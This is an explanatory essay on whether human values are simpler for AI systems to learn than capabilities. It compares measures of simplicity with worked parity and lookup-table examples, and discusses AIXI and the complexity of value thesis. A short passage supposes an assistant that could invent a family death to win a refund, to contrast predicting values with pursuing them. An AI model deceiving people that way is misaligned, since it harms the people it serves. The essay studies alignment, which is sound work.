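# How to measure whether human values are simpler to learn than capabilities

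## What is claimed when values are called simpler to learn than capabilities?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. A long-running dispute in the field is whether human values are easier for such a system to learn than capabilities. Capabilities are general skills such as reasoning, planning, coding and acting in the world towards a goal. Values are what people want and what they judge good or bad, which a system could predict, act on or pursue. If values are easier to learn, a system may well have them before it is powerful enough to do great harm, but if capabilities are easier, it may become that powerful first.

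Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in May 2024 that values are "relatively computationally simple" and that a language model picks them up with almost no extra training as it learns to predict text, because people write about values so much. He was responding to the claim by Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Soares expects that once an AI system starts to do well far outside the situations it was trained in, its good behaviour will not carry over with its skills.

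Joe Rogero argued the opposite in *Against Muddling Through*, a sequence of posts published on the forum LessWrong in October 2025. The sequence's first claim is that good is a smaller target than smart. Rogero thinks one sentence can describe the core of intelligence, which is to search the possible actions, find the ones that best bring about some goal, and take them. Rogero describes human values as a tangle of conflicting drives and doubts that anyone could fit them into a handful of pages. This view is close to what alignment researchers call the complexity of value thesis.

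Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope began an earlier round of the dispute in 2023 with their essay "AI is easy to control". They argued that values "cannot be very complex", because almost everyone in a society shares and understands them and children learn them within a few years (quoted in *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*, a critical reply). Science and technology, they said, can grow far more complicated because specialists divide the labour. They concluded that an AI system would learn morality early, and they put the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1%, as Steven Byrnes reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

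### How a language model is made

Most of these arguments concern large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers make it in stages. In pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text and at each point assigns probabilities to the words (or pieces of words) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The penalty for each word is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the network gave it before the adjustment. A probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of 1 bit, and 1/8 gives 3 bits. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

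Pretraining produces a model that continues text and, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, does not follow instructions. Given a question, it may well add three more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. Developers change this through post-training. They first train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, which they call supervised fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A program can often work out the score for a sum or a piece of code, but not for a condolence letter. For outputs like the letter, developers use a reward model, a second network that learns from thousands of human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer.

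The usual reward model is itself a language model with a small addition at the end, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The language model reads a prompt and a response and arrives at an internal state, a list of numbers $h$. The added part, a "linear head", multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give one score, $r = w \cdot h + b$. The scores of two responses A and B then give the probability that a person prefers A:

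$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, that comes to about 73%. Suppose $h$ has 4,096 entries and the language model has 8 billion weights. The head then has 4,097 trainable numbers, about one for every two million weights in the language model. So the reward model is very small if one counts only the head, and very large if one also counts the language model that produces $h$.

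Developers can also leave a model's weights unchanged and train only an adapter, a small set of added numbers that changes how the model behaves. Although adapters and heads are small, comparing the resources used in pretraining and post-training does not show whether values take less to learn than capabilities, because each stage contributes to both. Much of what a model knows about human values comes from the text it saw in pretraining, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

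### Five measures, and the arguments that rest on them

"Simpler" can stand for at least five different quantities.

| Measure | What one counts | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | The shortest program that produces or specifies the thing | Bits |
| Sample complexity | The examples a learner needs to reach a given error with a given confidence | Examples |
| Computation | The work of learning the thing, or of doing it once learned | Arithmetic operations |
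| Dimensions | The independent numbers inside a model that must change, or that carry the feature | Dimensions |
| Order of mastery | When a learner first does well enough on a test | Age, date or training step |

Millidge gave five arguments, and they do not all lean on the same row of the table.

1. Reward models are small and easy to train beside the models they help to train, and language models already judge ethical cases about as well as people do. The first half of this counts dimensions and computation, the second half mastery on tests.
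2. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad and will mostly do fine, whereas a system that is unsure how to act has to explore in just the right way. This uses none of the five measures. It lowers the standard that a judge of values has to meet.
3. Judging is easier than producing, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. That is a claim about computation.
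4. People rarely mistake a bad situation for a good one; their troubles come from not knowing what they want or from being unable to get it. Here the measure is mastery, seen in which of the two skills adults already have.
5. Young children know what they want well before they can bring it about, which is order of mastery again.

The fourth argument is weaker than it looks, because not knowing what one wants is surely a problem about values, and Millidge names it as one of the two main sources of human trouble. The fifth concerns a child's knowledge of its own wants, whereas an AI system would have to learn somebody else's. Millidge also cited the general struggles of AI agents, systems that use tools and take many steps towards a goal, as evidence that acting is the harder part. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents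 can finish doubles about every seven months. Fast progress does not make a skill simple, but it does mean that agents' struggles are now weak evidence for the argument.

The only measure in Rogero's opening post is how long a description of human values would be if it were written from scratch. None of the five arguments uses this measure.

### What counts as learning values, or learning a capability

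An assistant might learn human values in three senses. Suppose it could win its user a refund by inventing a death in the family. If it has learned to *predict* human judgements, it correctly estimates, when asked, that most people would condemn the lie. If it has learned to *behave* in line with human values, it writes an honest claim in cases like those it met in training. If it *pursues* those values as a goal, it chooses its plans for the sake of honesty, among other things, and would still write the honest claim in a situation unlike any in its training, where the lie would win the refund and nobody would find out. People can also have the first without the others, as a good con man does when he judges accurately what his victims think is right but deceives them anyway.

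There is little disagreement that AI systems can learn to predict human values. Soares, replying to Belrose and Pope in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, wrote that an AI system's ability to work out what humans want "was never under dispute", and that the hard part is getting it to care. Sam Marks, another critic of their essay, agreed in a comment on Byrnes's post that AI systems should be able to imitate human value judgements without great difficulty. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* likewise attributes the main obstacle to something other than mistakes about what supervisors want.

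Pope answered Soares that the essay had claimed more than prediction. It argued that values are easy for a network to connect to its decision-making, so a system would become aligned before it became capable of destroying civilization. That is a claim about pursuit, or at least about behaviour. More recent optimists also differ in whether they claim more than prediction. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) rests on the observation that people can now convey to a computer what they mean and prefer, which mostly concerns prediction. Davidad goes further in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, arguing that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading models grasped what it means to be good, beyond merely mirroring human values.

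"Capabilities" can also mean a method, the knowledge it uses, or performance. Suppose a van has to make 20 deliveries. The general *method* for finding the shortest route takes a few lines: list every order of stops, add up the distances, and keep the smallest total. The *knowledge* it needs is a map, which is much longer. *Performance* is getting the parcels to their doors by five o'clock, despite roadworks and a customer who has moved house. The method is too slow to use as it stands, because 20 stops allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 77 years. Someone who calls capabilities simple usually means the method, while someone who calls them hard means performance.

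### Five blanks

The claim "A is simpler to learn than B" is therefore incomplete without a specified target, learner, starting point, target score, and measure of simplicity.

A *target* can be defined exactly. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines a task as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution $p$ over the inputs, and a function $S$ that scores each input-output pair. The score of a program $P$ is its average over inputs drawn from $p$, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[S(x, P(x))]$. Suppose the inputs are dilemmas from an advice column, and an answer scores 1 if it matches the majority of a panel and 0 otherwise. A model that matches the panel on 870 of 1,000 dilemmas scores 0.87. It has learned the task if the *target score* $s$ is 0.85, but not if $s$ is 0.95. Replacing the advice column with decisions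 in a field hospital creates a different task, though people would still call both "human values".

"Values" can also mean either adults' preferences or the inborn drives behind them. Byrnes points out that reward models approximate the preferences. He guesses that the drives most relevant to safety, those related to compassion, would fill hundreds of lines of pseudocode, but says nobody knows what those lines are. Even if the drives are simple, an adult's sense of humour may not be.

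Byrnes and Belrose also disagree about the *learner*. Byrnes holds that "AI is easy to control" applies only to systems trained much like today's language models, so it would fail if powerful AI were trained another way. Belrose denied this in a comment, saying the arguments hold wherever developers can adjust a network's weights directly.

Two experiments show that the *starting point* can matter a lot, but that its effect is unreliable. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and alignment training, in which a model trains on synthetic documents about the principles it is supposed to follow. Two models given different documents could then go through identical alignment training and come out with different values. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports testing a similar stage on a model resembling o4-mini,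 one of the company's reasoning models. In that experiment, the effect did not carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour.

Neither Millidge nor Rogero fills in the blanks one by one, but what each wrote suggests the following.

| Blank | Millidge | Rogero |
|---|---|---|
| Target: values | Judging whether a situation is good | Pursuing human values as a goal |
| Target: capabilities | Acting well in the real world over long stretches | The general method of choosing actions that serve a goal |
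| Learner | A neural network trained on human text | Any mind |
| Starting point | A pretrained model | Nothing |
| Target score | About the level of human judgement | Close to exact |
| Measure | Dimensions, computation and order of mastery | Description length |

Rogero and Millidge make claims about different quantities, so both can be right. Suppose, with invented figures, that describing the general method behind capabilities from scratch takes 10,000 bits, while describing human values takes 10 million. Rogero is then right that capabilities are simpler. Suppose also that a pretrained model needs only 1,000 more bits to judge situations as people do, but 100 million more to run a small company for a year. Millidge is then right that values are simpler to learn.

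Rogero and Millidge each come close to granting the other's point. Rogero allows that the simple method may take vast resources to carry out in a messy world, and lists among the likely objections that practical competence may compress less well than human values. Millidge admits to not fully understanding how to instil values in an agent that acts partly on trained habit, which leaves open whether such an agent would pursue them.

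The conflict becomes more direct in Rogero's second post, which claims that goodness is harder to *achieve* than competence. Rogero expects that a developer who devoted half of the available resources to making a system smarter and half to making it nicer would progress much faster on the first. This is a prediction about what trained systems pursue, so Millidge's arguments about judging barely bear on it. Pope's reply to Soares does bear on it, because if values really are among the easiest things for a network to connect to its decisions, the half devoted to niceness should produce a lot of progress.

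## Can two measures of simplicity rank the same two tasks in opposite orders?

They can, and two artificial tasks show it with exact figures, which nobody has for values or capabilities.

One task is to learn a parity rule. A panel has 100 switches, and somebody has secretly picked 10 of them. The answer is "yes" if an odd number of those 10 are on, and "no" otherwise. Each example shows a random setting of all 100 switches and its answer. The learner starts with the form of the rule and has to find which 10 switches count.

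The other task is to learn 1,000 yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of 1,000 strangers owns a bicycle. Each example gives the answer for one stranger chosen at random. The facts are unrelated, so learning one doesn't help predict another. The test covers the same 1,000 people.

### Bits and examples

There are $\binom{100}{10} \approx 1.73 \times 10^{13}$ ways to pick ten switches out of 100. Numbering them all takes $\log_2(1.73 \times 10^{13})$, or about 44 bits, so 44 bits are enough to specify the parity rule. Unrelated facts leave no pattern to exploit, so the table takes 1,000 bits, one for each stranger. (Each task also needs a few lines of program to turn its description into answers, which does not change the order.)

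The parity rule also needs fewer examples. Take any wrong set of ten switches. At least one switch belongs to the wrong set but not to the right one, and flipping it changes the wrong rule's answer but not the right rule's. The two rules therefore agree on exactly half of all settings, and each example eliminates about half of the wrong rules that are left. After 30 examples about 16,000 wrong rules still fit, and after 44 about one does. After $m$ examples the expected number is at most

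$$\frac{1.73 \times 10^{13}}{2^m}$$

which first falls below 0.01 at $m = 51$. So 51 examples single out the rule with at least 99% confidence, and similar reasoning gives a general bound for any finite list of candidate rules. For $k$ secret switches among $n$, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, put the number of examples needed at roughly $k \log n$.

In the table, an example is useful only if it names a stranger the learner has not met. Once the learner has met $i$ of them, the next draw is new with probability $(1000 - i)/1000$, so the average wait is $1000/(1000 - i)$ draws. Adding up the waits gives

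$$1000\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{1000}\right) \approx 7{,}485$$

Meeting just the last stranger takes 1,000 draws on average. This is the coupon collector's problem, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses as a toy model of tasks in which a learner must meet every one of many concepts. Because 7,485 is only an average, a fair comparison with the 51 examples should use 99% confidence here too, which takes about 11,500 draws.

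The only way to learn the table is to memorise it, and this works because the same people appear in the test. If each test used newly drawn answers, a model could memorise every example and still gain no generalizable information, as Donoway and colleagues show.

### What the examples determine, and what a learner can compute from them

The 51 examples determine the parity rule, but the learner still has to find it. The crudest method is to try every set of ten switches, which takes nearly five hours at a billion sets a second.

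Linear algebra is much faster. Let $s_i$ be 1 if switch $i$ is one of the secret ten and 0 if not, and let $x_i$ be 1 if the switch is on. Each example then gives an equation

$$s_1x_1 + s_2x_2 + \dots + s_{100}x_{100} = y \pmod 2$$

where $y$ is 1 for "yes". About 100 such equations fix all 100 unknowns, and solving them takes something like a million elementary steps, a fraction of a second. But this uses twice as many examples as the rule strictly needs. With only 51 equations, at least 2⁴⁹ solutions remain (some 560 trillion), and the learner has to find the one that contains exactly ten 1s.

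Doing that search quickly on larger panels is an unsolved problem. In *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, Chen, Shu and Zhou (2024) know of no polynomial-time method (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$) when there are $\log n$ secret switches and far fewer than $n$ examples. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) credits the general question to Blum, who raised it in 1996. So even when every label is correct, the examples can determine the secret switches without anyone knowing a fast way to find them.

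Wrong labels make the difference much larger. Suppose one label in ten is wrong. Each label then carries about 0.53 bits instead of 1, so the 44 bits need at least 83 examples, which is not many more. The linear algebra suffers far worse, because it works by adding equations together and the errors pile up. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* proves that if each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, the sum of $t$ equations is correct with probability

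$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(1 - 2\eta)^t$$

For 50 equations and $\eta = 0.1$ that is 50.0007%, which is practically a coin toss.

One way around this is to keep drawing new batches of 100 equations until one contains no errors. Each batch has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of being error-free, so a laptop could do this. But with 1,000 switches, the chance that a batch of 1,000 equations has no errors is about 1 in 6 × 10⁴⁵.

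Searching a panel of 100 switches is still feasible, so the difficulty lies in how the work grows. With 20 secret switches among 1,000, the description grows from 44 bits to 138, and the number of noiseless examples that single out the rule grows from 51 to 145. Trying every set at a billion a second would take about 10²⁵ years. Cleverer methods are faster but still too slow. When a constant share of the labels is wrong, Chen and colleagues give the best known running time as about $(n/k)^{0.8k}$, against roughly $(n/k)^k$ for trying every set. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), no known algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than $k$. Nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible, although cryptographers have built several schemes on the assumption that it is.

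Learning the table requires no search. The learner records each answer, and if some labels are wrong, it waits until a stranger has come up a few times and records the majority label. With one label in ten wrong, the majority of three labels is right 97% of the time.

### Learners that work from averages

Neural networks learn by gradient descent rather than by solving equations. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the average error on a batch of examples. For a parity rule, this average gives almost no guidance, because a learner that has found nine of the ten secret switches and has one wrong will score 50%, the same as a learner that has found none.

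In the statistical query model, the learner never sees individual examples and can only ask for averages, each accurate to within some tolerance $\tau$. Barak and colleagues explain that one question can test only about $1/\tau^2$ candidate rules. With averages accurate to 0.01, that is 10,000 rules per question, so testing 1.73 × 10¹³ rules takes roughly 1.7 billion questions. For a fixed $k$, the number of rules grows as $n^k$, and the number of questions grows with it. Gradient descent is subject to the same limit unless its averages are extremely accurate and the network has a very particular design.

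Barak and colleagues also trained networks on small versions of the problem, with 10, 20 or 30 switches of which 2, 3 or 4 were secret. They tried 15 main designs, from ordinary two-layer networks to single neurons. Every design solved every version within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs, for at least one of the learning rates they tried. With most designs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly. While the error was flat, the weights on the secret switches grew steadily. None of a million runs succeeded unusually early, so the networks were not guessing at random until they got lucky.

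A panel with 10 secret switches among 100 is far beyond those tests. A later paper, *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), went up to 4 secret switches among 50, which gives 230,300 possible rules. The 100-switch panel has about 75 million times as many. Any estimate of how gradient descent would do on it is an extrapolation from theory and small cases. The estimate may be too optimistic, because Barak and colleagues found that the number of steps rose faster than their formula predicted as the panels got larger.

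Even the number of examples needed depends on the learner. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports that the limit on queries translates into about $n^{k-1}$ examples, and that a variant of gradient descent achieves this. For the panel that would be 10¹⁸. The estimate leaves out constant factors, but even if they reduced it a millionfold, the panel would need a trillion examples, against 7,485 for the table. So an ideal learner with unlimited computing power needs fewer examples for the parity rule than for the table, while a typical gradient learner needs more. Going over the same examples many times can reduce the number needed for the parity rule, as Barak and colleagues saw in their small cases, but it takes more training steps.

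### Lowering the target score

So far both tasks have had to be learned completely. Suppose the target score $s$ is only 90%, and that the learner guesses about strangers it has not met. Its expected score on the table after $m$ draws is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}(0.999)^m$$

which reaches 60% after about 220 draws, 90% after about 1,600 and 99% after about 3,900. Accepting 90% instead of perfection therefore saves nearly four fifths of the draws. It saves almost nothing on the parity rule, where even an ideal learner is at chance after 30 examples and has the whole rule after 51. A network trained by gradient descent would be useful on the table early on, and would most likely show nothing on the parity rule until shortly before it solved it. (Two of the designs in the 2022 experiments, both wide networks with an unusual kind of neuron, did improve steadily.)

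Once a network has learned either task, a single direction in the space of its internal activations can represent the answer, however hard the task was to learn. By this measure, the two tasks look equally simple. A single neuron can compute the parity rule as $\cos(\pi N)$, where $N$ is the number of secret switches that are on. This gives 1 for an even number and −1 for an odd one. The answer for a stranger can likewise be one number, positive for "yes" and negative for "no".

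| Measure | Parity rule | Table of facts | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 44 bits | 1,000 bits | Parity rule |
| Examples, ideal learner | 51 for 99% confidence | 7,485 on average | Parity rule |
| Examples, gradient learner using each example once | On the order of $n^{k-1}$ | Some thousands | Table |
| Computation, correct labels | About a million steps, given 100 examples | One entry per draw | Table |
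| Computation, some labels wrong | Best known method grows as $(n/k)^{0.8k}$ | A majority vote per stranger | Table |
| Directions that carry the answer | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| First to reach 90% under gradient descent | Later | Earlier | Table |

### Capabilities as a parity rule, values as a table

Many alignment sceptics think of capabilities as something like the parity rule and values as something like the table. Rogero, for example, contrasts a core of intelligence that can be stated in one sentence with a tangle of human drives.

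The picture oversimplifies both values and capabilities. Values are related to each other, so a learner can use each example to predict cases it has not seen. Somebody who learns that people condemn cheating a widow can make a good guess about cheating an orphan. Capabilities come in degrees. A program that plans three moves ahead plays better chess than one that plans two, and much of a person's competence is knowledge acquired piece by piece, like the entries in a table. Parity is an extreme case, in which a nearly correct rule scores no better than a hopeless one.

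But if the caricature were accurate, capabilities would have by far the shorter description, as Rogero holds, and a network trained by gradient descent would still learn values first. Inferring that a task will be learned sooner because its description is shorter therefore requires a further premise about how the learner searches. Some variants of description length try to build in such a premise by penalizing running time. Optimists also need a further premise if they infer that human judgements are short to describe because a network learns them early. Early learning alone is no evidence of this, because the network would also learn the bicycle table early, despite its long description.

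## Which has the shorter description, starting from nothing?

The bits in the parity rule were easy to count because its exact form was known. The exact form of human values or practical competence isn't known, so people can only argue about what the shortest description of each would have to contain.

### The shortest program

The standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. Take a computer $U$ that can run any program. The complexity of a string of digits $x$ is the length in bits, $\ell(p)$, of the shortest program $p$ that makes $U$ print $x$ and stop:

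$$K_U(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

One line of code can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, so that string has very low complexity. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one such record in 1,000 has a description more than ten bits shorter than the record.

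Applying the measure to values requires first writing them as a string, such as a list of verdicts on every situation that can be described on one page. For an intelligent agent, the string could list the action it takes after every possible history.

The answer depends on the computer. A program written for machine $V$ will also run on machine $U$ if one puts an interpreter in front of it, so the two complexities of any string differ by at most a constant, the length of the longer of the two interpreters needed to translate between the machines:

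$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c_{UV}$$

If that constant is 200,000 bits, it hardly matters for a string of ten billion bits, but it can easily reverse the order of two strings whose complexities are 2,000 and 20,000 bits. In the extreme case, a machine could have all of human values built in as a single instruction. Describing them would then take one bit, but the interpreter would be as long as a description of human values. "Starting from nothing" therefore has to mean starting from a simple machine that both sides accept.

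No program can compute $K$ for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. With a few more lines, it could go through all strings in order and print the first whose $K$ exceeds a million bits. The whole program would be perhaps 11,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. One can show that a description of a given length exists by writing it down, but there is no general way to show that nothing shorter exists. All the figures below for real systems are therefore upper bounds.

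### The case that values are long

The best-known statement of the complexity of value thesis is Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* (2016), published on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment theory. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who has to write an AI system that will do the right things without looking at humans any further. The thesis is that the system's goal would have to contain a great deal of information. This applies only to goals that describe the right things directly, so the thesis leaves open whether an instruction to study people and work out what they want, which Yudkowsky calls a "meta" solution, could be short.

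The page cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky argues against shortening the list by, for example, treating freedom as only a means to happiness. He says a system with little power might well give people freedom because it makes them happier, but a very powerful system that cared only about happiness would create more of it by filling the universe with brains set to maximum happiness. Anyone who objects to that outcome values something besides happiness.

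Finding out the truth is different, on this view, because it has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped people to answer questions such as where the fruit trees are, and the same abilities later let them work out general relativity. Yudkowsky thinks moral questions have no similar core, so a system trained to answer many of them correctly might still fail on an unfamiliar one.

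Yudkowsky divides the thesis into three propositions.

*Intrinsic complexity* means that values consist of many independent facts. Suppose a programmer tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI system. The system proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When the programmer corrects it, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a convincing simulation. The programmer explains that relationships have to be real, and the system asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something the earlier answers did not imply. Yudkowsky's earlier essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), makes the same point with a machine that brings about any outcome its owner can specify. The owner asks for his mother, who is in a burning building, to be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her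 body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

*Incompressibility* means that no elegant principle generates all these facts. Yudkowsky cites Jeremy Bentham's failed attempt to reduce value to pleasure, and argues that we should expect such attempts to fail because most strings of 1,000 bytes do not compress. He is right about the strings. The page gives the share that shrink to 990 bytes as under 1 in 1,024, and the actual share is far smaller, about 1 in 10²⁴. But the argument works only if values resemble a string picked at random. Values came from evolution, upbringing and argument, and strings with a history like that, such as English prose, usually compress quite well. Yudkowsky admits that there is no general proof that every simple principle must fail. Frankena's list is better evidence, though it shows only that people have not found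 such a principle.

*Fragility* means that leaving 50 bytes out of a 1,000-byte description might lose all of the value rather than 5% of it, for instance if those bytes encoded the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the result. The description therefore has to be accurate, but fragility does not by itself make it longer.

### An ideal agent in one line

A theorem supports the claim that truth-finding has a simple core. Ray Solomonoff defined a predictor that weights every program that might be generating its observations, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains that this predictor's predictions quickly converge to the true probabilities whenever those are computable.

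Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, extended this predictor in 2000 to an agent that acts, called AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, expects any model of human intelligence to be messy, but argues that ideal rational behaviour has a complete definition that fits on one line. At step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

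Here $a$ stands for actions, $o$ for observations and $r$ for rewards. The last sum covers every program $q$ that would have produced what the agent has seen so far, weighting each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The rest of the formula calculates the expected total reward across all possible futures and selects the action with the highest.

Suppose AIXI has one move left and only two programs fit its past. One is 10 bits long and predicts that the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. The other is 13 bits long and predicts that the right lever gives a reward of 5 and the left gives nothing. The first program is 3 bits shorter, so it gets 8 times the weight. The expected reward is therefore 8/9 for the left lever and 5/9 for the right, and AIXI pulls the left. It would pull the right if the second program predicted a reward greater than 8 for that lever.

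Rogero's one-sentence core of intelligence is an informal version of this formula. The formula and all its definitions might fill a page of 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence, so it is a serious candidate for what "intelligence" means in its purest form.

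But no computer can run AIXI, which Hutter calls the model's major drawback in his main exposition, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. For some incomputable quantities, a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, even though nobody can tell when it has settled. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that no such program exists for AIXI's choices, although they found one for an agent that comes as close to optimal as one likes. AIXI has a short mathematical definition, but strictly its behaviour has no Kolmogorov complexity, because no program produces it.

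Hutter also designed a bounded version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and gives each $t$ steps per move, so the work per move grows as $t \cdot 2^l$. Even for 1,000-bit programs, $2^l$ is about 10³⁰¹. Practical approximations have to simplify much further. Those that Hutter describes learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker without being given the rules. This shows that the idea can guide a real program, but these programs are a long way from being able to run a company.

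The formula also leaves out values, knowledge and the choice of $U$. Its rewards come from outside, and its knowledge comes from experience. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent whose starting weights, which depend on $U$, make it almost certain that it will receive zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary routine. If the routine is to sit still, the agent sits still and never discovers its mistake. The constant in Kolmogorov complexity, which can usually be ignored, can therefore determine whether the ideal agent does anything intelligent, and ruling out bad choices of $U$ may take further bits.

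### Four ways to pair them

Descriptions of working AI systems are much longer than a page. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes 64 billion bits, and the leading models are larger. These sizes are upper bounds on the shortest description, since a shorter program might do as well, but nobody has one. Comparing AIXI's formula with the full detail of human values therefore compares an ideal form of intelligence with a working form of values.

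The comparison also treats observation unevenly. AIXI can observe the world indefinitely, and its formula does not have to include anything it learns, whereas the complexity of value thesis requires the system's goal to be complete without further observation of humans. If observation were allowed for both, the description of values might shrink to a method for learning them. Without observation, the description of intelligence would have to include a great deal of knowledge about the world.

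Values might also have a very short description if computation were unlimited. Yudkowsky considers a machine with 100 internal states that re-runs evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one turns out much like humanity. Each state needs two instructions, one for when the machine reads a 0 and one for when it reads a 1. Each instruction uses one bit for the digit to write, one for the direction to move and seven for the next state. The machine would therefore take 1,800 bits, less than a tenth of the page that holds AIXI. Nobody knows whether such a machine exists. It would have to recognise the right species and infer its values from its behaviour or brains, and the definition of "what they value" could be the longest part.

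Yudkowsky limits the thesis to methods that are feasible and acceptable. This excludes the machine, which would use an absurd amount of computing power and mistreat the minds it created. The limit is reasonable, but it also excludes AIXI.

| | Ideal values (evolution re-run) | Working values (a judge that real computers can run) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ideal intelligence (AIXI)** | Both may fit on a page; the order could depend on the choice of machine | Intelligence is almost certainly shorter |
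| **Working intelligence (a capable AI system)** | Values are shorter, if the small machine exists | Unknown, but values can be at most slightly longer if the system understands people |

The bottom right cell matters most for building AI systems. It supports one firm conclusion, which is that if a capable system understands people well enough to predict their judgements, describing those judgements takes at most slightly more information than describing the system. The system plus a question is already a description of them, and a question of 1,000 characters adds at most 8,000 bits to the 64 billion. A description of the judgements alone might be much shorter, because it could leave out subjects such as organic chemistry. It would still need some worldly knowledge, since condemning a fraudulent mortgage requires knowing what a mortgage is. The conclusion does not cover capable systems that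 know nothing about people, such as a chess engine, which may well have a shorter description than any system that predicts human judgements. It also applies only to predicting values, not to pursuing them.

There is a separate dispute about how much any of these lengths affects what a neural network will learn. Rogero expects a concept to take more work to instill in a mind the longer its shortest description is. Belrose also thinks that networks favour "simple" functions, but would be "shocked" if that kind of simplicity had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

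### Drives in the brainstem

Some optimists look for a short description of values in the brain. Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out with random connections, and a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and is mostly hardwired. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the steering subsystem supplies the goals and reward signals that shape what the learning subsystem learns. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026) traces compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice to innate drives in the steering subsystem.

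Participants in the debate credit Byrnes with estimating that the steering subsystem amounts to thousands of lines of pseudocode. Five thousand lines of 40 characters would be 1.6 million bits, about 1/40,000 the size of the 8-billion-weight model. The genome gives a looser upper limit. It has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, so the inborn parts of human intelligence and human values together need at most about 6.2 billion bits, not counting the cell and the womb that read it.

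Pseudocode makes a drive's description look shorter than it is, because a line such as "feel distress when a friend is hurt" uses the concept of a friend without defining it. Byrnes treats this as a central puzzle, since innate drives must somehow connect to concepts that people learn during their lives.

Critics also object that values can need a long description even if the reward function has a short one. A mind's values depend on its experience as well as its rewards. Two children with the same drives, one raised among deer hunters and the other among vegetarians, may disagree as adults about whether it is wrong to shoot a deer. Describing the experience can take far more bits than describing the drives. A child who hears 15,000 words a day hears about 110 million by the age of twenty, or roughly a billion bits at ten bits a word. Most of those bits surely have no lasting effect on the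 child's values, so a billion is not an estimate of how long a description the values need. But that description could still be much longer than 1.6 million bits.

The objection applies equally to capabilities. An engineer's skill also comes from a learning procedure that may be short, followed by a long education. If the innate drives count as the description of values, then the brain's learning rules should count as the description of intelligence. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the length of either.

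### What GPT-4 changed

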